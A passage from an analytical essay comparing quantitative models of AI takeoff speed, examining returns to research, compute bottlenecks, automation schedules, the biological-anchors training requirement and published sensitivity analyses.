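
| Sample or method | σ, compute in FLOP | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction based on local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. In the FLOP version, however, calculating the price of compute differently lowers σ to 0.89, which makes labour and compute weak complements (ρ = −0.12). The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it does not rule out complements either. The FLOP version also seems to leave out something important. If it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs should not change σ, but doing so moves σ from 2.58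 to −0.10.

Both versions treat all labour as identical, so they can show what happens when a company hires more people of the usual kind, but not what it could do with researchers who think much faster or choose experiments much better. Davidson's argument depends largely on such researchers.

### What fixed compute does to the returns

Even at ρ = 0, where research input has no limit, a fixed supply of chips lowers r. Ho and Whitfill estimated the size of this effect from data on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. In continuous growth rates, and with a weight of 0.67 on compute,

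λ/φ = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This return assumes that labour and compute both grow. If only labour grows, r falls to about 0.32, because labour has only a third of the weight. Ho and Whitfill also estimated returns from the number of published papers in three areas of AI, and Chan and colleagues give the central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9. Dividing these by three gives 0.4 to 0.6. Chan and colleagues calculate that at returns of 1.2 to 1.9, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. With a Cobb-Douglas function and Ho and Whitfill's weights, progress would slow down instead.

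Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller correction for fixed compute, from 4 to 3. Dividing by three, with their other adjustments unchanged, would have given a final estimate of about 0.5 instead of 1.2. They kept the correction small because they thought frontier-sized experiments mattered most and the number of these experiments had not grown. If so, holding compute constant should lower the estimate only slightly. Their correction is a compromise between this view and the view that total FLOP is what matters.

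The belief that only frontier experiments matter supports the claim that labour cannot replace experiments. But it also implies that software has improved about threefold a year while the number of those experiments stayed roughly the same and the number of researchers grew. A sceptic who holds this belief has to explain why adding researchers helped in the past but would soon stop helping.

Whitfill and Wu's estimate was the only one from company data that Chan and colleagues cited on this question a year later. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, Eth and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks "mixed". They suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Such figures would replace the one-third ratio that Whitfill and Wu had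 to assume.

Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group improved its software. Random assignment would avoid a problem in the company data, where the most successful projects may attract both staff and compute. Another experiment would test whether algorithms developed in small training runs still help in large ones. Settling the question at the frontier would require a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

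## How fast automation spreads through tasks

A company still needs people for any research that AI can't do, however well AI labour can replace experiments. Every takeoff model therefore needs an automation schedule, a rule for how much of the work AI can do at each level of effective compute. The schedule determines how much AI has to improve during takeoff and how early it starts speeding up its own development.

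Davidson interpolates between the effective compute needed for 20% and for 100% of cognitive tasks, as he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The other models use different rules, and they also start the clock at different points:

| Model | Work that AI takes over | Schedule | Start of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Cognitive tasks, in research and in the wider economy | Interpolation between two fixed points | 20% of cognitive tasks |
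| GATE | All labour tasks | Flat at 10%, then a steady rise with each OOM | None defined |
| AI Futures Model | Coding, then research taste | S-shaped curve for coding, steady gains in taste with each OOM | All coding at an AI company |
| Forethought's main model | AI research | None, because AI already does all of it | All AI research |
| METR's model of February 2026 | AI research | S-shaped curve that never reaches 100% | None defined |

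Forethought's takeoff starts roughly where Davidson's ends, or somewhat earlier if AI research is easier to automate than other work. Most of the years in Davidson's estimate cover a period that Forethought's main model leaves out, so a short takeoff in one model and a long one in the other could both be correct.

The AI Futures Model treats coding and research taste as separate skills, which gives it a stage that the other models lack. An AI that does all the coding may still choose experiments badly, and takeoff then has to last at least until its taste catches up. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa instead treats early research taste as part of the planning that coding already involves. If he is right, the interval between the Automated Coder and a superhuman researcher might be much shorter.

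Whether AI ever automates all coding tasks in a model can depend on the upper limit of the automation curve. An ordinary S-shaped curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so the AI Futures Project made its curve level off at 105%, which Kwa found somewhat arbitrary. AI can then do all coding tasks when an ordinary curve would have reached 95%. With a slope in the middle of Kwa's range, an ordinary curve would need another 2 orders of magnitude of effective compute to go from 95% to 99%.

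### GATE's gap in orders of magnitude

Epoch AI set GATE's default gap at 55% of the distance from the largest training run of early 2025 to full automation, but did not convert it into OOMs. The calculation is simple:

distance = log₁₀(10^36.5 / (5 × 10^25)) ≈ 10.8 OOMs

gap = 0.55 × 10.8 ≈ 5.9 OOMs

Davidson's best guess was 4 OOMs, but his gap starts at 20% of tasks and GATE's starts at 10%. (*GATE* defines the fraction using the compute needed for 20% automation, but its simulation equation starts from 10%.) On GATE's schedule, going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes 5.3 OOMs.

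Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the percentages refer to different sets of tasks. Epoch AI based the initial 10% on the share of world output spent on computing and on Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's estimate of how much automation changed the content of work between 1987 and 2017. Most of that 10% is therefore work that machines took over before modern AI. Davidson weighted tasks by their value in 2020 and thought in 2023 that AI could readily automate less than 1% of them.

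If 0% on Davidson's scale corresponds to 10% on GATE's, his 20% corresponds to 28%, and GATE's remaining distance to full automation shrinks to 4.8 OOMs. Davidson also allowed about 2 OOMs for the climb from 1% to 20%, which makes his full distance from 1% to 100% about 6 OOMs, nearly the same as GATE's 5.9. The comparison is approximate because GATE's tasks include physical work, but it suggests that the two models differ little in total distance and more in how automation progresses over it. Davidson's schedule rises slowly at first and more steeply after 20%, while GATE's rises at a constant rate.

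The two models differ more in the range of gaps they allow. Davidson considered anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. GATE's users can't set the fraction below 0.4, which gives a gap of 4.3 OOMs at the default training requirement. A user who wants a narrower gap has to lower the training requirement as well. Epoch AI warns that narrower gaps can make automation too "jumpy" for the computer to find a good plan. So GATE shows no very abrupt takeoffs partly because its solution method handles them badly.

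### How the shape of the schedule changes the duration

Kwa's curve looks much slower than either of these. In the middle of his range, going from automating 20% of AI research tasks to automating 99% takes 7.4 OOMs, and more than half of that is the stretch from 80% to 99%. If Davidson's gap of 4 OOMs were spread evenly, that stretch would take about one OOM.

How many years this adds depends on how much partial automation speeds up progress. Suppose that effective compute would grow by one OOM a year if AI gave no help. Automating a share f of the tasks raises research input by a factor of 1/(1 − f) if people move to the rest. Progress might speed up by that whole factor, by its square root if much of the extra effort is wasted, or not at all. None of the models reports the figures below. They are a separate calculation that takes only the schedule from each model, with Davidson's and GATE's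 rising evenly from 20%:

| Schedule | Distance | Years with no speed-up | Years with a square-root speed-up | Years with a full speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 20% to 100% | 4 OOMs | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| GATE, 20% to 100% | 5.3 OOMs | 5.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Kwa, 20% to 99% | 7.4 OOMs | 7.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

With no feedback, the choice of schedule nearly doubles the duration. With the full speed-up, Kwa's long tail hardly matters, because research is running 5 to 100 times as fast by the time AI reaches it. AI then crosses the 4 orders of magnitude between 80% and 99% automation in about three months. So a modeller who expects the last few tasks to be very hard gets a long takeoff only if the feedback is also weak. Feedback is weak in Kwa's own model because its exponent on labour is between about 0.1 and 0.35.

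The length of takeoff also depends on whether a modeller raises only the upper end of the gap or both ends. If the hardest tasks turn out to need ten times more effective compute and the 20% point stays where it is, the gap widens by one OOM and full automation comes later. If the 20% point also rises tenfold, takeoff starts later but the gap stays the same. Evidence that some tasks are unexpectedly hard for AI therefore lengthens takeoff only in the first case.

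### When GATE's first new tasks become automatable

GATE's defaults imply that AI starts to do more than it could in early 2025 at about 10^30.6 effective FLOP, which comes from subtracting the 5.9-OOM gap from 10^36.5. GATE's allowance for extra computation at runtime adds 2.5 OOMs at the default settings, so a training run of about 10^28.1 effective FLOP is enough, around 230 times the largest run of early 2025. These thresholds and the dates below are calculated from the defaults and don't appear in *GATE*.

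Epoch AI estimates from recent data that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, and software efficiency about threefold. At those rates, the largest run by October 2026 would have used roughly 5 × 10^26 actual FLOP, equal to about 3 × 10^27 effective FLOP in 2025 terms. That is still three to four times too small to reach the threshold, which the largest run would cross in spring 2027, or in autumn 2029 without the allowance for runtime computation. Individual runs don't follow the trend exactly. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5.

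On GATE's schedule, the AI of autumn 2026 can do no larger a share of the world's work than the AI of early 2025. This is hard to believe for coding, because AI agents now write and test working software from a written description, and the longest coding tasks they can complete have grown several times longer. It is more plausible for the economy as a whole, as Epoch AI's own trial of AI on office work shows.

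In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member gave AI agents three tasks from their own work:

- **Rebuilding GATE's website.** Anthropic's Claude Code made a working site from the paper and the original page, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. The writer gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding by the end of 2026 and an even chance by late 2027.
- **Writing an article from survey data.** After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the writer would still rather have started again from scratch. The forecast was 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2028 or early 2029.
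- **Moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites.** OpenAI's Atlas browser copied the main text to one of them but invented the footnotes. The forecast was 10% by the end of 2026 and 50% by mid-2028.

It was one person's informal test, with less than an hour spent on each task, and newer models have replaced the ones it used. Still, it shows why a benchmark can overstate automation. By then OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had matched human experts on GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from many occupations, but Epoch AI saw only muted economic effects. The writer expected that once AI could do all three tasks, the job would shift towards tasks it still couldn't do.

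The test also gives a reason not to rank tasks by how long they take people. AI did worse at moving the article, which would take a person about two hours, than at rebuilding the website, which would take several days. Epoch AI cites a finding that AI's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking. Davidson and Epoch AI avoid this problem in principle, because their schedules order tasks by the computation AI needs. The AI Futures Project's time horizons come from coding tasks, so they are weak evidence of when AI could do other work.

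Epoch AI's guess that automation would begin to spread after another decade also fits the simulation poorly. The guess assumed that training runs would grow by five orders of magnitude in that time, to about 10^30.5 FLOP. That figure includes only physical computation, while the simulation also includes software progress and runtime computation, so on recent trends its largest run crosses the threshold in about two years. GATE's planner could cross it in 14 months by putting all the computing power available at the start, about 10^28 effective FLOP a year, into one training run.

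A wider gap would start automation sooner. With the fraction at 0.8, the top of the permitted range, AI starts to take over new tasks as soon as the simulation begins. That would fit the evidence on coding better, but it would widen the gap to 8.6 orders of magnitude and slow the rest of automation.

### The biological anchors behind 10^36

All of these dates depend on the training requirement. Davidson's 10^36 and GATE's 10^36.5 both go back to Cotra's Bio Anchors report. She took a weighted average of estimates based on several biological quantities, or anchors, that might indicate how much computation AGI needs. The largest anchor was the computation done by all animal brains during evolution, most of it by nematode worms. Others started from a single human brain and varied with how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years.

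Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) and thought the anchors had held up. He pointed out that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, which is based on a human brain planning over hours to days, barely changes the result. He also thought the average fit how far AI had come since 2020 and how far it still seemed to have left to go.

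The first point shows that the average doesn't depend much on the strange anchors, and the second compares it with an impression. Neither tests the number, and no measurement of the requirement exists because nobody has yet trained an AI that can do every task.

According to Alexander, the forecast went wrong in its estimate of software progress. Cotra relied mainly on OpenAI's image-recognition study, which tracked the computation needed to match a 2012 system. She assumed slower progress for AGI than the study had found, because researchers can improve more easily on a narrow test with a clear score. She also wrote that she had spent the least time on this input. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts her forecast at about 30% a year and the actual gain at about 200%. Later research found that software improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier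 had become an easy task.

Cotra and Davidson also made smaller errors elsewhere, and overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had expected. GPT-3, the largest language model when Cotra wrote, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, 13 orders of magnitude short of 10^36. Closing that gap takes 23 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year, until 2043, but less than 13 years at 10.7-fold, until 2033.

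Alexander goes further and says that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once John Crox, who wrote its 2025 update, puts in the newer growth figures. Those figures alone bring the date forward only to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from Crox's lower training requirement of about 10^32. The 2030 date therefore depends on replacing the anchors' number, so it can't be evidence for that number.

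David Schneider-Joseph, who had advised both Davidson and Crox, raised a more basic problem in a comment that Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* later highlighted. Cotra assumed that AI would be about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. She based this on comparisons of human technology with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

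If he is right, the requirement isn't tied to any particular year's software. Yet Davidson ties it to 2020 software and GATE to 2025 software, a difference of 2.4 orders of magnitude if software improves threefold a year. The anchors can't settle which reading is correct, so GATE's failure to adjust for software progress after 2020 is more a sign that the number was never precise enough to adjust than a simple mistake.

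Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and early critic of the report, distrusted the anchors altogether and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such approach had appeared by early 2026. The closest candidate was the 2024 arrival of models that produce more reasoning before they answer, which he considers too small a change to count. Both takeoff models can represent this change as computation used at runtime instead of in training, but it makes the size of the training run a weaker guide to what AI can do than it was in 2020.

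Cotra moved her median date from the 2050s to 2040 in 2022. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year, according to a summary of her forecasts from Planned Obsolescence. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest training runs will have reached roughly 10^30 FLOP in 2020 terms by then. Her forecast therefore implies some chance that about a millionth of 10^36 FLOP is enough for AI that can do nearly all AI research. Research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so the requirement for everything else could still be high. A month later she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

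### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

Measurements of present-day AI research could determine a schedule's current level and slope. Kwa put the automated share of AI research tasks in January 2026 at 25% to 50%, which in his model means that AI speeds up research labour by a factor of 1.33 to 2. He described his inputs as "basically educated guesses".

Kwa's range is hard to reconcile with Crox's estimate that AI could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks in late 2024. Effective compute grows 13-fold a year in Kwa's model, and at that rate even his steepest curve rises from 2.5% to only about 14% by January 2026. Starting from 10%, the top of Crox's range, the share would reach 23% on a middling curve and 41% on the steepest. AI might have improved faster than any of the curves allow, but Kwa and Crox were probably measuring different things. Crox estimated the share of tasks AI could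 do, while Kwa's share can be worked out from how much time AI saves, and a tool can save some time on every task without fully automating any of them.

Kwa suggests better ways to measure the current level, such as randomised trials of AI's effect on researchers' speed, or records of real coding sessions in which a judge assesses how hard each task was and whether the AI succeeded. Repeating such trials over time, or giving older models the work people now hand to newer ones, would measure the slope.

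The slope matters more to his forecast. In his simulations, slow automation delays 99% automation past 2036 only if effective compute has to grow more than 37-fold for AI to go from automating 50% of tasks to 73%. His range of about 4.5-fold to 67-fold includes that threshold, so even a rough measurement would help.

AI's share of algorithmic improvements can also overstate how much it speeds up research, if people would soon have found the same improvements themselves. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm with a robot that helps to pick apples, since many observers think AI is so far taking only the low-hanging fruit. A company could report that AI made half of its improvements even though the hard half took people as long as before. Using that share as f in a takeoff model would start the simulation too far up the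 curve.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the strengths of the links in each feedback loop to assess whether AI's help is already enough to keep progress accelerating. Suppose, for illustration, that AI that is 1% better raises research output by 0.5%, and that 1% more research output makes AI 1.2% better. The product is 0.6, so an initial 1% improvement in AI leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and the total levels off at 2.5%. If the product were above 1, each round of improvement would be larger than the last.

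In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation from existing data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though they appear to be getting stronger. Two of the researchers work at METR, which says in a note on the paper (METR, 2026) that it wants to know whether to expect AI's already rapid progress to speed up.

This estimate measures the strength of the whole loop at today's level of automation, so it combines the effects of the schedule, the substitution between tasks and the returns to research. It can't show that r is below 1, because the first link is weak while people still do much of the research, and even a model with a very fast takeoff would predict a product below 1. The rate at which the product is rising would distinguish the models better, because it depends on the slope of the schedule.

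Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad ability, since AI might get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. Davidson's model can represent part of this by making research easier to automate than the rest of the economy. GATE has one schedule for all tasks and no separate share for research, so it cannot represent rapid gains confined to AI research.

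## Which settings account for the different durations

The returns to research, the substitutability of inputs and the automation schedule all affect how long takeoff lasts in a model. The reported duration also depends on which points are chosen as the start and end of takeoff, so the durations have to cover the same interval before the settings can be compared.

### What each model times

| Model | Start | End | Computing power | Headline duration |
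|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | Grows, with help from AI | 5 years at best guesses; median of about 3 years |
| GATE | None defined; AI does 10% of tasks at first | None defined | Grows as fast as the planner chooses | None; the main gains take about a decade |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Fixed for training | About 1 year |
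| AI Futures Model, December 2025, Lifland's settings | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Grows on a preset path | Median of about 5 years; Lifland's own estimate is 2 |
| Forethought (2025) | AI does all AI research, with 900 times the labour | None; the model counts progress within a fixed time | Constant | About a 60% chance of at least 3 years of progress within 1 year |

The length of a modeled takeoff depends partly on when the model starts measuring it. Across Davidson's simulations, the median doubling time for software is 2.9 years when full automation is ten years away, 2.4 years when it is five years away, and 0.2 years (about ten weeks) when it is one year away. Most of the acceleration happens in the last two years, so a model that starts measuring then will give a short takeoff even if it matches Davidson's in every other respect.

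A single set of simulations can give two durations, depending on which tasks are counted. Davidson's median is 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy but 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. The research duration is longer because the model allows for research being easier to automate. AI then reaches 20% of research tasks earlier, when progress is still slow, so the measured period starts earlier and lasts longer.

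Some of the disagreement about speed remains when the interval is the same. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* equates the step from full research automation to a superintelligent AI researcher with six years of recent progress. *AI 2027* covers roughly that step in eight months, whereas Forethought's rule takes about 26 months at its median settings. The 26-month figure is calculated from the paper's settings, with six years of progress counted as 48 doublings of software and the ceiling placed 88 doublings away. The paper's text also implies a ceiling of 44 doublings, in which case software would never complete the 48 doublings.

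Davidson's 2023 estimate of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence is shorter than Forethought's 26 months, but he expected the supply of chips to be growing very rapidly by then, while Forethought's model assumes no added chips.

### What the published sensitivity analyses found

Davidson tested his model by moving one setting at a time from its conservative value to its aggressive value and leaving the others alone. He ranked the settings by their effect on takeoff duration:

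1. The AGI training requirement
2. The FLOP gap
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel
4. The returns to software research
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. How much the cognitive tasks AI can't yet do hold back research
7. How far extra thinking time can replace training

Davidson's summary ranks the effects of the settings but doesn't give their sizes. Epoch AI, which ran the analysis, calls it "superficial". The analysis changes one setting at a time, so it also misses the effects of changing several together. In the Monte Carlo analysis, Davidson made high training requirements more likely to occur with wide gaps, and made fast growth in one kind of AI spending more likely to occur with fast growth in the others. He thought he had probably made these links too strong, which would exaggerate the most extreme outcomes.

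The *Takeoff speeds report* does give durations for five complete scenarios, with and without AI's help:

| Scenario | Years from 20% to 100% with AI's help | Years without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, best-guess settings | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.5 |
| Medium, best-guess settings | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8 |
| Long, best-guess settings | 15.7 | 63.6 | 4.1 |
| Medium, aggressive settings | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
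| Medium, conservative settings | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7 |

The labels short, medium and long appear to match three cases in Davidson's summary, in which AGI needs about 10^33, 10^36 and 10^39 FLOP and the gap is 3, 4 and 6 OOMs. If so, doubling the gap from 3 to 6 OOMs makes takeoff about four times as long. In the long scenario, each OOM also takes longer to cross, because the biggest training run already uses a large share of the world's chips.

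The other settings matter even more when they all change together. In the medium scenario, takeoff lasts 67 times as long with conservative settings as with aggressive ones. Davidson put the overall effect of AI's help at about 2.5 times, but it varies a good deal in the table. AI's help matters less in the aggressive case, where the gap is narrow and rising investment in training runs can close most of it before AI has had much time to contribute.

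The parallel-research penalty ranks third because a harsher penalty lengthens the delay between faster growth in research and faster progress, and takeoff consists largely of sudden increases in research growth. Davidson fitted the model to past progress, so if he assumes a harsher penalty, which makes past research input worth less, he also has to assume higher returns to explain the same progress. These two changes cancel out if research keeps growing at its old rate, but not when it suddenly speeds up.

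In *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, a user of the model's website increased the penalty by changing the setting from 0.7 to 0.1. Doubling research effort makes progress about 62% faster at 0.7 but only 7% faster at 0.1. The change delayed full automation by five years at the best-guess settings and by about two years at the aggressive ones. The test measured the date of full automation, though, and a later date doesn't always mean a longer takeoff.

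The same caution applies to the AI Futures Model, whose website has five main sliders for the settings that most affect dates and takeoff. According to METR, the time-horizon setting can delay the Automated Coder by 21 years. But that setting affects the period before the model starts measuring takeoff, so we can infer little about takeoff duration from the delay.

Takeoff duration depends more on research taste, and a modest disagreement about taste is enough to turn a slowdown into an acceleration. At Lifland's December settings, r is 0.79 if only taste improves. With φ unchanged, r rises to about 1.2 if Kokotajlo's steeper taste slope and slightly higher estimate of a top researcher's taste are used instead. Each doubling of taste then takes about 11% less time than the last, instead of 20% more. Lifland's August 2026 taste settings give an r of about 0.91, more than halfway from 0.79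 to 1. These figures are calculations from the published settings.

How much a setting matters also depends on what else changes in the model. Thomas Kwa found that labour's share of research hardly affected the date in his model for METR, even though he varied it from 12% to 35%. Labour and computing power both grow quickly in that model, so their relative shares make little difference. In Forethought's model, computing power stays constant, so a lower labour share directly lowers r.

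### How much Forethought's three inputs matter

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives the initial speed-up, r and the distance to the software ceiling as the three inputs that drive its results. It states only the effect of the speed-up exactly: doubling it makes the whole explosion happen twice as fast and doubles the peak pace. The paper illustrates the other two with curves. Applying its rule to the same 48 doublings, or six years of progress, makes the effects easier to compare:

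| Setting changed | Time for six years of progress |
|---|---|
| None (speed-up of 8, r = 1.2, ceiling 11 years of progress away) | 26 months |
| Speed-up of 2 | 8.8 years |
| Speed-up of 32 | 6.6 months |
| r = 0.6 | About 50,000 years |
| r = 2.4 | 3.6 months |
| Ceiling 7 years of progress away | About 120 years |
| Ceiling 14 years of progress away | 17 months |

Over this much progress, halving or doubling r changes the duration more than dividing or multiplying the speed-up by four. The 50,000-year figure means that research runs into diminishing returns long before software has improved that much, and is not a literal forecast. Raising the ceiling from 11 to 14 years of progress shortens the duration by nine months, but lowering it to 7 years makes the target almost unreachable.

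Forethought's headline probabilities depend mostly on the initial speed-up, but the time AI takes to reach a much higher level of ability depends more on r and the ceiling.

### Swapping GATE's returns into Forethought's rule

The effect of r is easier to see without a ceiling, so r stays constant in the calculations below. At Forethought's medians the first doubling takes 11 days, and its rule makes each later doubling q times as long as the one before:

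q = 2^(p(1/r − 1))

time for n doublings = first doubling × (q^n − 1)/(q − 1)

With Forethought's medians of p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, q is 0.966. Using GATE's r of about 0.44 instead raises q to 1.307.

| Doubling time before automation | Speed-up | r = 1.2, 10 doublings | r = 1.2, 20 doublings | r = 0.44, 10 doublings | r = 0.44, 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | 98 days | 5.5 months | 500 days | 21 years |
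| 3 months | 2 | 13 months | 22 months | 5.5 years | 85 years |
| 3 months | 32 | 25 days | 42 days | 126 days | 5.3 years |
| 12 months | 8 | 13 months | 22 months | 5.5 years | 85 years |

Lowering r from 1.2 to 0.44 makes the first 10 doublings take about five times as long, and the first 20 about 46 times as long. The choice of endpoint therefore matters much more when r is low. Going from 10 doublings to 20 multiplies the time by about 1.7 at r = 1.2, and by more than 15 at r = 0.44.

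Changing the speed-up or the original doubling time only lengthens or shortens the whole path in proportion. A speed-up of 2 instead of 8 makes every entry four times as large, and so does GATE's starting doubling time of 12 months instead of 3. The two rows are identical because the first doubling takes six and a half weeks in both. Using 12 months exaggerates the difference between the models, since about half of the gap between 3 and 12 months comes from Forethought's broader definition of a doubling.

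The 21 years needs a warning too. Keeping p at 0.3 while lowering r to 0.44 implies a φ of 0.69, more than twice the value in either model. Davidson and Houlden's simulations can produce the same kind of combination, because they draw r and p independently. They defend this on the grounds that the best evidence concerns r, so a higher p should come with a higher φ. But when the aim is to borrow GATE's settings, it makes more sense to take both of its exponents:

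| Settings | p | φ | r | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's medians | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 98 days | 5.5 months |
| GATE's r, Forethought's p | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 500 days | 21 years |
| GATE's λ and φ | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 213 days | 2.6 years |
| GATE's λ before the conversion to dollars | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 90 days | 4.7 months |

With both exponents from GATE, twenty doublings take 2.6 years instead of 21. The value of r is the same in each case, but a low p makes the slowdown much gentler.

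The last row leaves out Epoch AI's adjustment for the effect of research spending on wages. Without it, GATE's settings produce a slightly faster explosion than Forethought's, so most of the apparent disagreement over returns comes from that adjustment.

The last row also assumes that research needs only labour. If half of it depended on a fixed supply of computing power, as Forethought assumes, p would fall to 0.2 and r to 0.63, and twenty doublings would take about a year and a half.

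### Adding GATE's ceiling

By default, GATE caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its 2025 level, or 13.3 doublings. If all of that improvement is still available when AI takes over research, efficiency can double ten more times but not twenty, however large the speed-up or r.

The time needed for the first ten doublings depends on how r changes as software approaches the ceiling. If r stays at 1.2 until the ceiling, they still take 98 days. If r falls by an equal amount with each doubling, as in Forethought's model, they take 128 days, and software reaches its thirteenth doubling after about ten months. At r = 0.44 and p = 0.3, the steady fall slows progress much more, and the first ten doublings take 6.7 years instead of 500 days.

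Davidson and Houlden admit that the steady fall in returns could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse while software is still far from the ceiling, if further progress needs enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within one order of magnitude of the ceiling.

The two models also count doublings differently, because Forethought counts each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings of software. In Forethought's units, GATE's ceiling is almost 27 doublings away, so twenty doublings become possible and take nearly a year at r = 1.2.

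GATE caps software improvement at four orders of magnitude above the 2025 level. If software improves a thousandfold before AI can do all the research, only one order of magnitude remains. That allows 3.3 doublings of training efficiency, or 6.6 in Forethought's units, so even ten doublings are impossible. In this case the ceiling determines the outcome, and the value of r hardly matters.

### High returns with a speed limit

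The effect of one setting can depend on another. At r = 1.2, moving Forethought's ceiling from 7 to 14 years of progress raises the peak pace of software progress only from about 10 to 11 times its old level. At r = 2.4, the same change raises it from about 110 to about 1,400 times. At the 1,400-fold pace, software would double every hour and a half with a fixed supply of chips.

It's hard to believe that researchers could run and learn from experiments that quickly. A limit on the pace of progress changes what r can do:

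| Fastest possible pace | r = 3.6, 20 doublings | r = 1.2, 20 doublings | r = 0.44, 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.6 months | 5.5 months | 21 years |
| 16 times the old pace | 4.2 months | 5.5 months | 21 years |
| 8 times the old pace | 7.5 months | 7.5 months | 21 years |

These times assume an initial speed-up of 8, p = 0.3 and no limit on the speed-up. With a limit of 16, progress at r = 3.6 reaches its top speed after five doublings and loses most of its advantage. With a limit of 8, progress starts at its top speed, so how far r is above 1 no longer matters. Whether r is above or below 1 still matters, because progress at r = 0.44 slows from the start and the limit never constrains it.

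The compute bottleneck produces a limit of 8 when the substitution parameter is −0.2, the weights are equal and λ is 0.6. Even with this limit, the table's figures favor fast takeoff because they allow progress to stay at the limit indefinitely.

Other settings affect duration by changing how far AI has to improve. Two examples are Davidson's FLOP gap and the choice to end the takeoff at a superintelligent researcher rather than at superintelligence in every field. Doubling the gap doubles the duration if progress is constant, less than doubles it if progress accelerates, and more than doubles it if progress slows.

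### Why GATE can't be turned into Forethought's model

The swap puts GATE's numbers into an equation that GATE doesn't contain. Forethought's rule assumes that better software immediately provides more research labour, whereas in GATE only the planner can raise research input, by spending more. GATE's r of 0.44 describes the return on research spending, so neither the 21 years nor the 2.6 years is a GATE prediction.

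Under GATE's equation, the duration depends heavily on the research budget. To keep software improving at a steady rate, the planner has to multiply research spending by 2^(0.32/0.14), or about 4.9, each time efficiency doubles. Spending that starts at $5 billion a year would reach about $14 trillion after five doublings and $67 trillion after six, in a world economy that starts at $110 trillion. If spending stayed at $5 billion a year, ten doublings would take about 37 years, even without a ceiling.

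Raising λ to 0.4 would increase r to 1.25 and make each extra dollar more effective, but the research budget would stay the same until the planner changed it. On this point, the equations support the suspicion Ryan Greenblatt expressed in his review for Epoch AI that adjusting GATE's parameters couldn't make up for the modelling choices he disagreed with.
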